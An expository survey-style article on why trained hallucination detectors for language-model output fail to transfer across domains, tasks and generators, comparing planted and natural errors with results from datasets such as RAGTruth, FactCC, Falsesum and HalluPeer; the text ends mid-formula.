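# Why hallucination detectors fail on new domains, tasks and generators

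## How trained hallucination detectors work and what can change after training

Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that their source does not support. These statements are called hallucinations, and a trained hallucination detector is a model that has learned from labelled examples to flag them. For example, a local news story reports that the Norfolk coroner declared a gold pendant treasure, but an otherwise accurate summary says Ohio instead of Norfolk. The detector takes the article and the summary and returns a number between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.93, as the probability that the summary contains a hallucination. If the user has set the threshold at 0.5, a score of 0.93 leads the detector to report a hallucination.

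The example comes from Goyal and Durrett (2021), who use it in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* to show how a program can create training data by swapping one place name for another. A detector trained on thousands of such swaps should catch the Ohio error. Whether it also catches a real summarizer's mistakes, or a wrong dose in a discharge letter, depends on how closely they resemble its training examples. In *Mycelium*, a survey of detectors and their benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe a general trade-off in which more supervision often improves accuracy on data like the training data but makes a detector less portable across generators, domains and definitions of a hallucination.

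### Three kinds of detector

Text classifiers work from the words alone. In the simplest version, Goyal and Durrett join the article and summary into one sequence and run it through a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors but does not generate text. A small classification layer on top then outputs probabilities for "factual" and "non-factual". Training requires only one label per article-summary pair. Their finer-grained model parses the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words and judges each link separately. If the article fails to support even one link, the whole summary counts as non-factual. In one of their examples, the article supports the link between "seven" and "games" but not a link that makes the games the thing arrested. This model needs labels for individual links, which come either from the program that planted the errors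 or from people who marked which words were wrong.

Entailment models, which are closely related to hallucination detectors, learn to judge whether one text follows from another. They are trained on sentence pairs that annotators marked as entailed, contradictory or neutral, and users then apply them to a source and a claim. Itkin (2026) combines an entailment model with other signals in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. For every word of a response, Itkin computes 33 numbers, including the word's overlap with the source, entailment scores for its sentence, and its improbability under a small outside language model. A recurrent network, trained on words that people marked as hallucinated or sound, processes these numbers in sequence and gives each word a score.

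Other researchers fine-tune a language model to act as judge. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B to write out the hallucinated spans in a response, given the response, its source and an instruction. On held-out responses from the same dataset, it reached an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo prompted without fine-tuning. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged responses that really contain a hallucination, and recall, the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags.) Detectors can also be trained on artificial errors. Those in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of scientific peer reviews, learned only from errors that the language model Qwen3-32B had injected. A judge that writes its answer as text gives a verdict without a graded score, so users have no threshold to adjust.

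A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) collected activations from Llama-2-7B and other models as the models processed a prompt and generated an answer. They then trained logistic regressions and random forests to predict the answer's label from those activations. Most probes likewise use the generator's own activations, so they cannot be used on a generator whose interface does not expose its activations.

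Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, remove that restriction with a separate model, the observer, which processes a finished response and generates nothing. They feed it the source, the question and the response in one pass, take the activations at a layer near the middle, discard those that belong to the source and the question, and average the rest into a single vector. The reason for discarding them is that responses to the same passage share those tokens whether or not they are faithful. They then standardize each coordinate with the training mean and standard deviation and keep the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most. Calling the result z, logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b such that

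P(hallucinated) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

fits the labels of 15,090 human-annotated responses. A response counts as hallucinated if annotators marked any span in it. The observer itself does not change during training.

### The datasets that recur

The summarization dataset CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with human-written summaries of several sentences, which reuse much of the article's wording. XSum, another summarization dataset, uses the first sentence of each BBC article as its summary, so a model trained on it learns to write a highly compressed sentence and often to add facts that are not in the rest of the article. Detector research uses collections of machine-written summaries of these articles that people have labelled. The CNN/Daily Mail collection has 503 article–summary pairs from ten generators, and the XSum collection has about 2,500 pairs with highlighted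 words.

RAGTruth, a dataset by Niu and colleagues, covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a generator writes from retrieved documents. Its three tasks are answering everyday questions from three passages, writing an overview of a restaurant or bar from a structured record and some reviews, and summarizing news. Six generators from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama-2-chat) responded to each of 2,965 sources, producing 17,790 responses. Two human annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response. For example, one passage gives weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the response gives weeks 20 to 32, and the annotator marked that phrase as a conflict with the source. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, so it is less certain exactly which words are wrong than whether a response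 contains an error.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is mostly synthetic. For 10,000 examples each of question answering, dialogue and news summarization, the researchers had ChatGPT write two plausible but wrong versions of a correct output, each with a different prompting style, and then pick the one harder to tell from the truth. In one example, the question concerns a road that U.S. Highway 60 serves, and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70. A smaller part consists of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, 19.5% of which people labelled as hallucinated. Belikova and Rykov place PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset, in a third category between natural and synthetic errors. Its generators had to answer without the context they needed, so they made the errors themselves, but under conditions that made errors likely.

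### Ranking scores and drawing a line

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated example higher than a random sound one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated summaries scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound summaries scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one hallucinated and one sound summary, the hallucinated one scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

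AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a user needs one to decide which summaries to flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the summaries that scored 0.9 and 0.6. It correctly classifies one of the two hallucinated summaries and two of the three sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 58%, the average of 50% and 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both hallucinated summaries without adding a false alarm and raises balanced accuracy to 83%.

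If every score halves on a new kind of document, the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.83. But no score exceeds 0.5, so the detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level of guessing. Moving the threshold to 0.175 restores balanced accuracy to 83%. If the new documents had scrambled the order instead, no threshold would have helped. A detector said to have "collapsed" on new data may have either problem. A few labelled examples may be enough to reset the threshold, but a lost ranking calls for new training.

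The two measures also rank real detectors differently. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several on the same 2,700 RAGTruth test responses. Their largest probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large, a classifier that Kovács and Recski had trained on RAGTruth's highlighted spans, and 0.663 for MiniCheck, an entailment model trained on other data. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, LettuceDetect had a higher F1 than the probe, 0.792 against 0.763. The researchers kept the threshold at 0.5 because tuning it on the test data would give an upper bound on performance. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead reports its fine-tuned detector's F1 at whichever threshold maximizes it. That figure shows how well the detector can perform with a well-placed threshold, but gives little indication of how it would perform with an old threshold reused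 on new data.

### Inputs, base rates and labelling rules

Belikova and Rykov describe a benchmark as a probability distribution over four things, namely the input to the generator, its output, the available evidence and the label, together with a rule by which annotators assign the label. Folding the first three into one symbol x, and writing y = 1 for hallucinated and y = 0 for sound, gives a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits as

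p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

A detector is trained on data from one distribution and used to check texts from another. The two distributions can differ in three ways.

A shift in the inputs, such as longer sources, unfamiliar vocabulary or a different writing style, changes p(x). The correct label for each text stays the same, so a detector that had learned the true rule everywhere would lose no accuracy. Real detectors learn an approximation that holds for texts like their training examples. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the source supports the text. Itkin found that the features based on word improbability partly track the generator's style, which would make them unreliable for a generator with a different style.

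A shift in the base rate changes p(y), the share of hallucinated examples. It can change what a score means even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose one in three responses is hallucinated, as are half of the responses with a score of 0.5. If the overall share falls to one in ten, while hallucinated and sound responses each look the same as before, only about 18% of the responses with that score are hallucinated. One can correct for this effect if one knows the new rate.

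A shift in the labelling rule changes p(y | x), so the same text gets a different label. RAGTruth's annotators marked any detail missing from the source as hallucinated, even if it might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. The people who labelled HaluEval's 5,000 ChatGPT responses could look facts up with a search engine, and would presumably accept that statement if they confirmed it. A detector that correctly applies RAGTruth's rule therefore makes errors under HaluEval's.

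In practice, a change seldom matches just one of these. When a detector moves from planted errors to natural ones, the hallucinated inputs look different, while the sound ones may not. The base rate of hallucination usually changes too, because the makers of a synthetic dataset choose it. The labelling rule can also change. A program that corrupts reference summaries labels every original as sound, but Goyal and Durrett cite a human annotation study that found about 75% of XSum's reference summaries noisy or non-factual.

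A new generator has a different style, different typical mistakes and a different base rate of hallucination. On RAGTruth's test set, GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 55.8%. The change affects a probe on the generator's own activations more severely, because the activation vectors of different models have no fixed correspondence, so weights learned on one model are meaningless on another.

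A new task changes the form of the source and output, for example from an article to a structured record, and RAGTruth's hallucination rates differ widely by task. Its task based on structured records also needs its own labelling rule. The annotators counted a hallucination when a response treated an empty field as a "no", but another dataset could reasonably do the opposite. A change of domain, such as from news to medicine, mainly changes the inputs, but it can also change the labelling rule if specialists with stricter standards label the data.

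### How a transfer experiment works

To measure transfer, researchers train a detector on data A, then compare its scores on held-out examples of A and on data B. The held-out examples are needed because a detector can memorize its training data. One probe that Rathmayr and colleagues fitted on all 5,120 activation coordinates reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training examples and 0.801 on RAGTruth's test split. Both sets came from the same source, so the gap is ordinary overfitting, and reducing the activations to 512 directions nearly closed it. Only a further drop from held-out A to B counts as a failure to transfer.

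A detector trained on A may score lower on B simply because B is harder, so the score of a detector trained on B is a useful comparison. Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. The best of them had a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on held-out XSum examples, and none did better than 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail. A detector trained on synthetic errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries scored 76.7% on the same CNN/Daily Mail test set, so a much higher score was possible there. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss a new threshold would recover, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold and the paper gives no AUROC for this comparison.

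With only two datasets, it is also hard to tell which change lowered a detector's performance. Probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth lose between 0.10 and 0.17 AUROC on HaluEval's summaries. Both datasets take news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, so neither the task nor the subject matter is an obvious cause, but the generator, the origin of the errors and the source of the labels all differ. The direction of the test can also matter. Itkin obtained an AUROC of 0.744 when training on PsiloQA and testing on RAGTruth, and 0.634 in the reverse direction.

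A cleaner design varies one factor and holds the others fixed. *HalluPeer* trains on errors injected by Qwen3-32B, then builds new test sets with errors injected by two other models, using the same error categories and procedure. If a dataset contains several generators, tasks or domains, researchers can leave each one out of training in turn. Itkin trains on five of RAGTruth's six generators, tests on the sixth, repeats this for each generator, and averages the results.

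When one generator is held out of training on RAGTruth, the sources behind its responses are still in the training set, because each source comes with responses from all six generators. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore ran the experiment three ways. The first removes the generator and matches the amount of training data. The second also keeps every test source out of training. The third is a control that keeps the generator in and changes only the size of the training set, to measure the effect of size alone.

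The comparison score must be chosen with the same care. The study's best system, which averages the probe's score with LettuceDetect's, reaches an AUROC of 0.924 on all test responses together, but 0.896 when AUROC is computed separately for each generator and then averaged. Part of the pooled figure comes from telling generators that hallucinate often from generators that rarely do, which is easier than finding the bad responses of any one generator. Comparing this system's pooled score with an average over held-out generators would therefore show a drop of about 0.03 even if the detector transferred perfectly. Scores for the six individual generators fall on both sides of the pooled score, from 0.858 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.934 for Llama-2-13B-chat.

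## From manufactured errors to errors models make on their own

Natural errors take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to compare each text with its source and most texts turn out to be sound. For *HalluPeer*, two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews against the submitted papers and found 20 hallucinations, one for every 58 reviews. Goyal and Durrett put the share of erroneous summaries in a CNN/Daily Mail validation set at 14%, so collecting 10,000 erroneous ones would mean reading about 70,000. Careful readers also disagree. When Goyal and Durrett marked the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which spans were errors only 74% of the time.

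A program that plants an error in a correct text avoids most of this work. It records which words it changed, so it labels the examples automatically, and it can produce as many examples of each kind of error as the researchers want. Goyal and Durrett had 50,000 rule-made examples for CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 2,000 human-labelled training examples for XSum. For some tasks there is no alternative. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, found no labelled hallucinations for translation from Sinhala to English, so they manufactured a dataset of 45,000 sentence pairs. This approach works only if a detector trained on planted errors also recognizes the errors that generators make in ordinary use.

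### How researchers manufacture errors

FactCC, a dataset and detector that Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020, creates errors using rules. Goyal and Durrett illustrate these rules on the sentence "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version." One rule swaps an entity, changing iPad to iPhone. Others change 3.0 to 10, replace "its" with "her", insert "not" after "has", or add noise such as a doubled word ("has has been accused"). For its correct examples, FactCC uses sentences translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning.

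Rule-generated errors can be made harder to spot by taking the replacement from the article itself, as Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) do in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*. In one example, their program changes the number of people sickened on a cruise ship from 100 in the reference summary to 95, which also appears in the article. Checking whether the number appears in the source would miss this error.

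Goyal and Durrett also used a paraphrasing model. Such models often use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences during writing and ranks them by probability. The researchers gave the model a reference summary and kept the tenth-best candidate, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases drift from the original meaning. They then labelled any new information in the paraphrase as non-factual. In a paraphrase of a summary about a gold pendant, for example, the link between "created" and "necklace" counts as an error. A neural network made this mistake while writing a sentence, much as a summarizer would. But nobody checks the individual labels, so a harmless rewording can be labelled an error.

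*FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model, T5-base, to write false summaries without any false summaries as training data. A program first extracts the events in an article and its reference summary. Each event consists of a predicate, such as "plead guilty to", and its arguments, which specify who did it, to whom and where. The program drops one randomly chosen argument from each event, shuffles the rest into two lists and blanks out parts of the summary. T5-base receives the lists and the gapped summary and learns to restore the original sentence.

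To produce an error, the program deletes the correct pieces from the lists, and the model fills the gaps with something else from the article. "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". Intrinsic errors like this one combine material from the source wrongly, while extrinsic errors add information that the source does not contain. A control code determines which kind the model writes. For extrinsic errors, the program also hides the correct pieces during training, so the model learns to invent plausible ones. In one example, an alliance that was pressing for action at a climate conference becomes one that plans to impose limits on emissions.

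Some of these sentences are true because the model picked an equivalent phrase or guessed the original wording. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that 86% of the intrinsic and 81% of the extrinsic ones conflicted with the article, so about one "hallucinated" training example in six has the wrong label.

### How real errors differ

Goyal and Durrett compared manufactured errors with those of real summarizers by sorting both into the same categories. They illustrate the categories with an article about Apple's dispute with the Australian consumer watchdog, in which a lawyer called Paul Anastassiou mentions a network that Telstra operates:

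- An entity error gets a name, date or quantity wrong. "Paul Telstra", which fuses the lawyer with the company, is an intrinsic one.
- An event error gets wrong what happened or who did it. A summary in which somebody "held a press conference" that the article never mentions contains an extrinsic one.
- A noun-phrase error attaches a wrong or invented modifier to a noun that is not a name.
- Ungrammatical, repetitive or wholly garbled text goes into a remaining category.

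The researchers then read 100 XSum summaries by BART, at the time a leading summarizer, and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models. On XSum, whose reference summaries often add facts themselves, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. The CNN/Daily Mail summarizers rarely invented anything. Most of their errors were intrinsic event errors, made when compressing a sentence or merging two. One summary said two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

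FactCC's rules almost never produce an error like this one. The only intrinsic event errors they make in any number come from swapped pronouns. Summarizers also make such different errors on the two datasets that rules imitating the errors on one would still miss those on the other. The counts come from small samples, and the two researchers assigned the categories themselves (they agreed on the category 84% of the time), but the difference between 60% extrinsic errors and hardly any is too large for these limitations to explain.

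Detectors trained on the planted errors failed accordingly. The table covers two designs, one that classifies the summary as a whole and one that judges each grammatical link. It gives their accuracy on held-out errors from the same recipe and their balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries, both in per cent.

| Training data | Detector | Held-out planted errors | Human-labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
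| CNN/Daily Mail, rules | whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, rules | link by link | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, paraphrases | whole summary | 91.2 | 64.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, paraphrases | link by link | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| XSum, rules | whole summary | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| XSum, rules | link by link | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| XSum, paraphrases | whole summary | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| XSum, paraphrases | link by link | 97.1 | 53.0 |

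All eight detectors exceed 90% on planted errors. On real CNN/Daily Mail summaries most of them score between 72% and 77%, and on real XSum summaries they do little better than guessing. The paraphrases gave worse results than the rules on CNN/Daily Mail, although they should have been more realistic. A developer could not have predicted the problem from the held-out score, which rose steadily during training while accuracy on the human-labelled CNN/Daily Mail summaries fluctuated.

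Another probable cause of the failure on XSum is that both recipes treat its noisy reference summaries as correct. A detector trained this way learns to accept invented details, which annotators marked as hallucinations in the test set. CNN/Daily Mail's references are much more reliable, which may partly explain why planted errors worked better there.

Training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries worked far better than training on 40,000 or more manufactured examples. Much of the gain came from labels that marked which words were wrong. The link-by-link detector reached 78.7% when annotators' highlights identified the wrong links. It reached 70.9% when trained with only a verdict on each summary, under the assumption that at least one link missing from the article was wrong. The whole-summary classifier reached 65.6%.

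The researchers also ran the 78.7% detector over XSum's training summaries and had BART ignore the flagged words during further training. Seven people then judged the resulting summaries of 50 articles and, on average, rated 46.5% of them factual, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training. The detector's flags were evidently informative about text outside its test set.

On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the best of the detectors trained on human-labelled XSum summaries scored only 55.9%. Training on natural errors therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, since a detector trained mostly on invented facts has seen few muddled events. Errors are also much more common in XSum summaries, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of the drop.

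Cao and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier with a model that corrects summaries, where any edit counts as a detection. The model edited 95% of summaries with planted errors and restored 62% of them exactly. Among 62 CNN/Daily Mail summaries with real errors, it edited 19 (31%) and fixed 11 (18%), even though any correction that made the summary consistent with the article counted as a fix. It also edited fewer of the summaries that had no errors, 9% compared with 26% in the planted test, so it was less likely to edit summaries of either kind.

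### Recognizing a planted error without reading the source

Detectors score high on planted errors partly because many of these errors look wrong even without the source. Utama and colleagues measured this by training classifiers on the summaries without the articles. A hallucination is a mismatch between a text and its source, so a classifier that never sees the source should do little better than guessing. On FactCC's data, the language model RoBERTa still classified 82% of the examples correctly, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. Even a simple model that averages word vectors reached 60%.

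The rules can produce sentences that are suspicious whatever the article says, such as "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over her new iPad" or one with a doubled word. A detector that relies on such shortcuts will do well on held-out FactCC examples and badly on the output of a fluent summarizer, which seldom makes grammatical mistakes. Some of the 82% may instead reflect plausibility, because a swapped name can make a sentence unlikely to anyone who knows the subject. That cue has some value, but it also fails on summarizer output, where invented claims are usually plausible.

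Falsesum's sentences are harder to classify without the article. Given only the sentences, RoBERTa classified 69% correctly and the word-vector model 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa still did better than guessing, so Falsesum reduces the shortcut without removing it.

An entailment model trained with FactCC data also learned a second shortcut: it tended to pass any summary that reused much of the article's wording. Utama and colleagues divided the human-labelled FactCC test summaries into five groups by their overlap with the article. In a group with an overlap score of about 0.9, the model called nearly everything consistent, so its balanced accuracy was close to 50%. CNN/Daily Mail summarizers make their typical error in summaries like these, by joining two copied fragments into a false statement. The model trained with Falsesum data did better in all five groups, and its lead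 was greatest in this high-overlap group.

To measure how much the better data helped on real errors, the researchers trained RoBERTa on an ordinary entailment dataset plus 100,000 examples from one recipe and tested it on four collections of human-labelled machine summaries. The average score was 51.4% with the entailment data alone, 69.0% with FactCC's examples added and 74.2% with Falsesum's. Leaving out Falsesum's intrinsic errors lowered the score by 5.0 points, and leaving out its extrinsic errors lowered it by 2.2. The researchers attribute this difference to the test collections, which lean towards CNN/Daily Mail, where intrinsic errors predominate. They also built Falsesum from CNN/Daily Mail, so it improves detection where detection was already easier, and the results are weaker evidence about XSum.

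### The same dispute in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have also argued over manufactured errors. As Obeysekara and Jayatilleke recount it, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treated detection as labelling each word of a translation, and made their training data by corrupting good sentences and having BART rebuild them into fluent but wrong ones. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) objected that such errors differ fundamentally from those translation systems produce. They described natural hallucinations as oscillatory, meaning that the output repeats itself, or as strongly or fully detached from the source sentence. They also found that the translation system's confidence, measured as the log-probability of its output, often did as well as far more elaborate metrics.

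Obeysekara and Jayatilleke took the first approach but added a check to address the objection. They corrupted English reference translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their antonyms, and exchanging subject and object ("The client contacted the manager"). They also had a translation model rewrite the English with a lot of randomness. About 43% of the corrupted sentences combine two of these changes. None of the changes involves the Sinhala source, so a detector could in principle learn to recognize tampered English and ignore the Sinhala.

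The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they replaced each Sinhala source with an unrelated one of similar length. The trained detector's AUROC fell from 0.970 on held-out planted errors to 0.540, close to guessing. It also flagged every sound translation paired with the wrong source, compared with 4.5% of those paired with the right one. Second, they trained a new detector on the English alone, and it reached 0.850. Tampered English is therefore easy to recognize without the source, but the detector trained with the source did come to depend on it. The two tests together are better evidence than a source-blind score alone, which shows only that a shortcut exists. They don't show how much of the 0.970 comes from cues in the English that the detector uses alongside the source.

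The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the detector would do on natural hallucinations. They ran it on eight systems' translations of 1,485 Sinhala sentences, and it flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but without human labels nobody can say how many of those flags were right. Some were probably false alarms caused by the way the researchers labelled their training data. They aligned each randomly rewritten sentence with its reference and marked any word that differed noticeably in spelling as a hallucination, even "said" in place of "stated", so the detector learned to flag synonyms.

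Planted errors may also mislead researchers choosing between methods. On the manufactured test set, the trained detector ranked sentences much better than log-probability did (an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.880), and when Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tuned a combination of signals, log-probability received a weight of zero. Guerreiro and colleagues had found log-probability hard to beat on natural hallucinations. The two comparisons used different languages and tested log-probability against different methods, so they don't contradict each other outright. But I would expect log-probability to behave differently on the two kinds of error, because a planted error is text that the translation system did not produce, whereas a natural hallucination is the output that the system ranked highest.

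### Real errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* offers the best evidence that planted errors can be good enough. Its method is far more elaborate than FactCC's. Language models divided nine broad kinds of error into 205 specific ones, such as giving a citation the wrong year, and human experts decided which ones overlapped. For each sentence of a real review, a model then judged which errors would fit naturally. Qwen3-32B rewrote the sentence to include one of these errors, and a further check discarded any rewrite that still meant the same as the original.

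The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen3-32B on such reviews from the ICLR 2024 conference and tested it on the 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024. The two experts had labelled those reviews without seeing any detector's output. The detector found all 20 hallucinations, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Flagging the same number of reviews at random would have caught four or five.

Of the 1,161 reviews, 20 contained a real error and 1,141 were sound. The detector flagged all 20 with errors, but also 252 (22.1%) of the sound ones, so its precision was 20/272, or 7.4%. An editor would have to check nearly 14 flagged reviews to find one real error, compared with 58 reviews without the detector. The researchers present it as a first screen before a human or a stronger model. Its precision is low mainly because errors are rare. If half of all reviews contained one, the same detector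 would have a precision of 82%.

The table compares this detector with others that the researchers tested on the same reviews. The prompted models were not trained on HalluPeer's data. The precision figures are calculated from the counts.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | Sound reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
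| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on injected errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Fine-tuning on injected errors helped both Qwen models on both counts, so it did more than change how many reviews they flagged. The drop from injected to real errors was small compared with the results from 2021. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 89.2% on held-out injected reviews from ICLR 2024, about half of which were hallucinated, and its balanced accuracy on the real reviews works out at 89.0%.

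The kinds of mistakes behind the score did change, however. The detector caught 88% of injected errors and raised false alarms on about 10% of sound reviews. On the real reviews, it caught every error but raised false alarms on 22% of the sound ones. One likely reason is that the researchers had built their dataset only from reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, the summary that a senior reviewer writes before the decision, whereas the real test included reviews of every quality. They also noticed that the detector tended to flag reviewers who merely repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

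Three things limit what the 20 out of 20 result shows. With so few errors, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83% at the 95% confidence level. The real errors that the experts found also seem to have been easier to detect than the injected ones, since Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning recognized 95% of NeurIPS reviews with a real error but only 61% of those with an injected one. If the detector flagged a subtle error that the experts had overlooked, the table would count it as a false alarm. Finally, these natural errors came from human reviewers, so the experiment does not test whether the detector would find the errors a language model makes when it drafts a review.

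In a separate check, the researchers ran their fine-tuned detector over 13,803 NeurIPS 2024 reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flagged cases. They confirmed 11, or 5.5%, which is close to the precision in the smaller test. In one, a reviewer named Phi-3 as the language model in a paper that used Phi-2. In another, a reviewer wrote that a method minimizes a value that it maximizes. These small slips in otherwise fluent prose resemble the entity swaps and reversals that FactCC's rules produce. Planted errors may therefore be more like the mistakes of careless human reviewers than those a summarizer makes when it merges two sentences.

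### What has changed since 2021

The detectors have changed the most. Goyal and Durrett's detectors started from a language model with 110 million parameters, which had to learn what counts as a factual error almost entirely from manufactured examples. The Qwen3-32B detector in *HalluPeer* started from a model that could already find 19 of the 20 real errors when prompted, before any training on manufactured errors. That training let it find the last one and removed 85 of 337 false alarms. Much of the transfer to real errors therefore came from what the model could already do. Goyal and Durrett's 2021 result is still the better guide for anyone training a small classifier from scratch on manufactured errors, an approach that remains attractive because the classifier takes little compute to run.

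The methods for producing training data have also changed. Language models now write errors on request, as in MiniCheck's training data, or label summaries generated by summarization models, as in TrueTeacher. Tests that remove or swap the source can expose the crudest shortcuts before a detector is used. Belikova and Rykov still caution, however, that performance on synthetic data may not carry over to the errors models make naturally. On planted errors, the review detector scored about 89% accuracy and the Sinhala translation detector scored 0.970 AUROC. Researchers had to label 1,161 real reviews by hand to find out how well the first result carried over.

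## Errors from generators the detector was not trained on

Natural errors also come from particular generators, and a detector may still be in use after newer models have replaced the ones it was trained on. All six generators in RAGTruth date from 2023. Someone who trains a detector on their responses may later use it on a different model from the same year, or on a much stronger one released two years later. The model from the same year probably makes similar mistakes in a different style. The stronger model may make different kinds of mistakes, since developers train newer models to avoid the errors that people noticed in older ones. Detectors have mostly worked well on new generators from the same period. Some have lost a great deal of accuracy on newer, stronger ones, although part of the best-known evidence comes from a dataset that its makers designed to be hard.

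### A different generator from the same period

Itkin trained detectors on RAGTruth, leaving out each of its six generators in turn. The average word-level AUROC on the held-out generator was 0.808, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on all six, a relative loss of 3.8%. Held-out AUROC was highest for Llama-2-70B (0.829) and lowest for GPT-4 (0.781).

Changing the generator may lower the score by less than 3.8%, because the 0.840 is a pooled figure and the 0.808 is an average over single generators. Switching from pooling to averaging alone lowered the score of Rathmayr and colleagues' best system by 0.028, nearly as much as the 0.032 that Itkin's detector lost. Scores on single generators also suggest a smaller effect. When Itkin compared the 33 features with probes on one generator's responses at a time, the features reached 0.833 on Mistral-7B and only 0.770 on Llama-2-7B. However,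 RAGTruth's generators all responded to the same sources, which makes the test easier than one in which a new generator writes about new documents.

One group of features did perform worse after the change. Itkin compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, one hallucinated and one not. When different generators had written the two, the small outside language model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was 0.295 higher on the hallucinated response. When the same generator had written both, it was only 0.090 higher. About two thirds of the apparent signal therefore came from the difference in generators. The full detector loses little performance on a new generator, probably because it also compares the response with the source, using word overlap and entailment scores.

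Probes can also work on another generator's text if the probe's own model reads it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as molecular biology, famous people and court cases, with no source text. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer and labelled them as supported or not.

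For each of the five models, the researchers trained a probe on that model's own labelled answers. Each probe combines a linear classifier on a late layer's activations with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the earlier layers. To check another generator's answer, the probe's own model processes the finished text, as in *Grounding Probes*. Such probes reached an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 on their own model's text, and typically 0.02 to 0.04 less on the other models' text. The researchers also trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Checking text this way requires an extra pass through a second model, which a probe on the generator itself avoids.

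Claude's labels may make this transfer look slightly better than it is. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 details. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If Claude makes the same kinds of labelling mistakes on all five models' answers, a probe can learn those mistakes on one model's answers and be scored as correct for repeating them on another's.

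### What carries over and what does not

Moving the text between models works much better than moving the classifier. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on one model's activations and applied it to another's, after mapping both into a space with the same number of dimensions. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on five pairs of models, about the same as guessing. To measure how well the activations of different models correspond, the researchers found, for each answer, the ten answers with the most similar activations in each model. Only 3% to 11% of these neighbours were the same in both models.

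Deng and colleagues then looked for a signal that would survive the move. For each pair of tokens t and t′ in an answer, they computed

R(t, t′) = exp(−|t − t′| / τ) · ‖h(t) − h(t′)‖,

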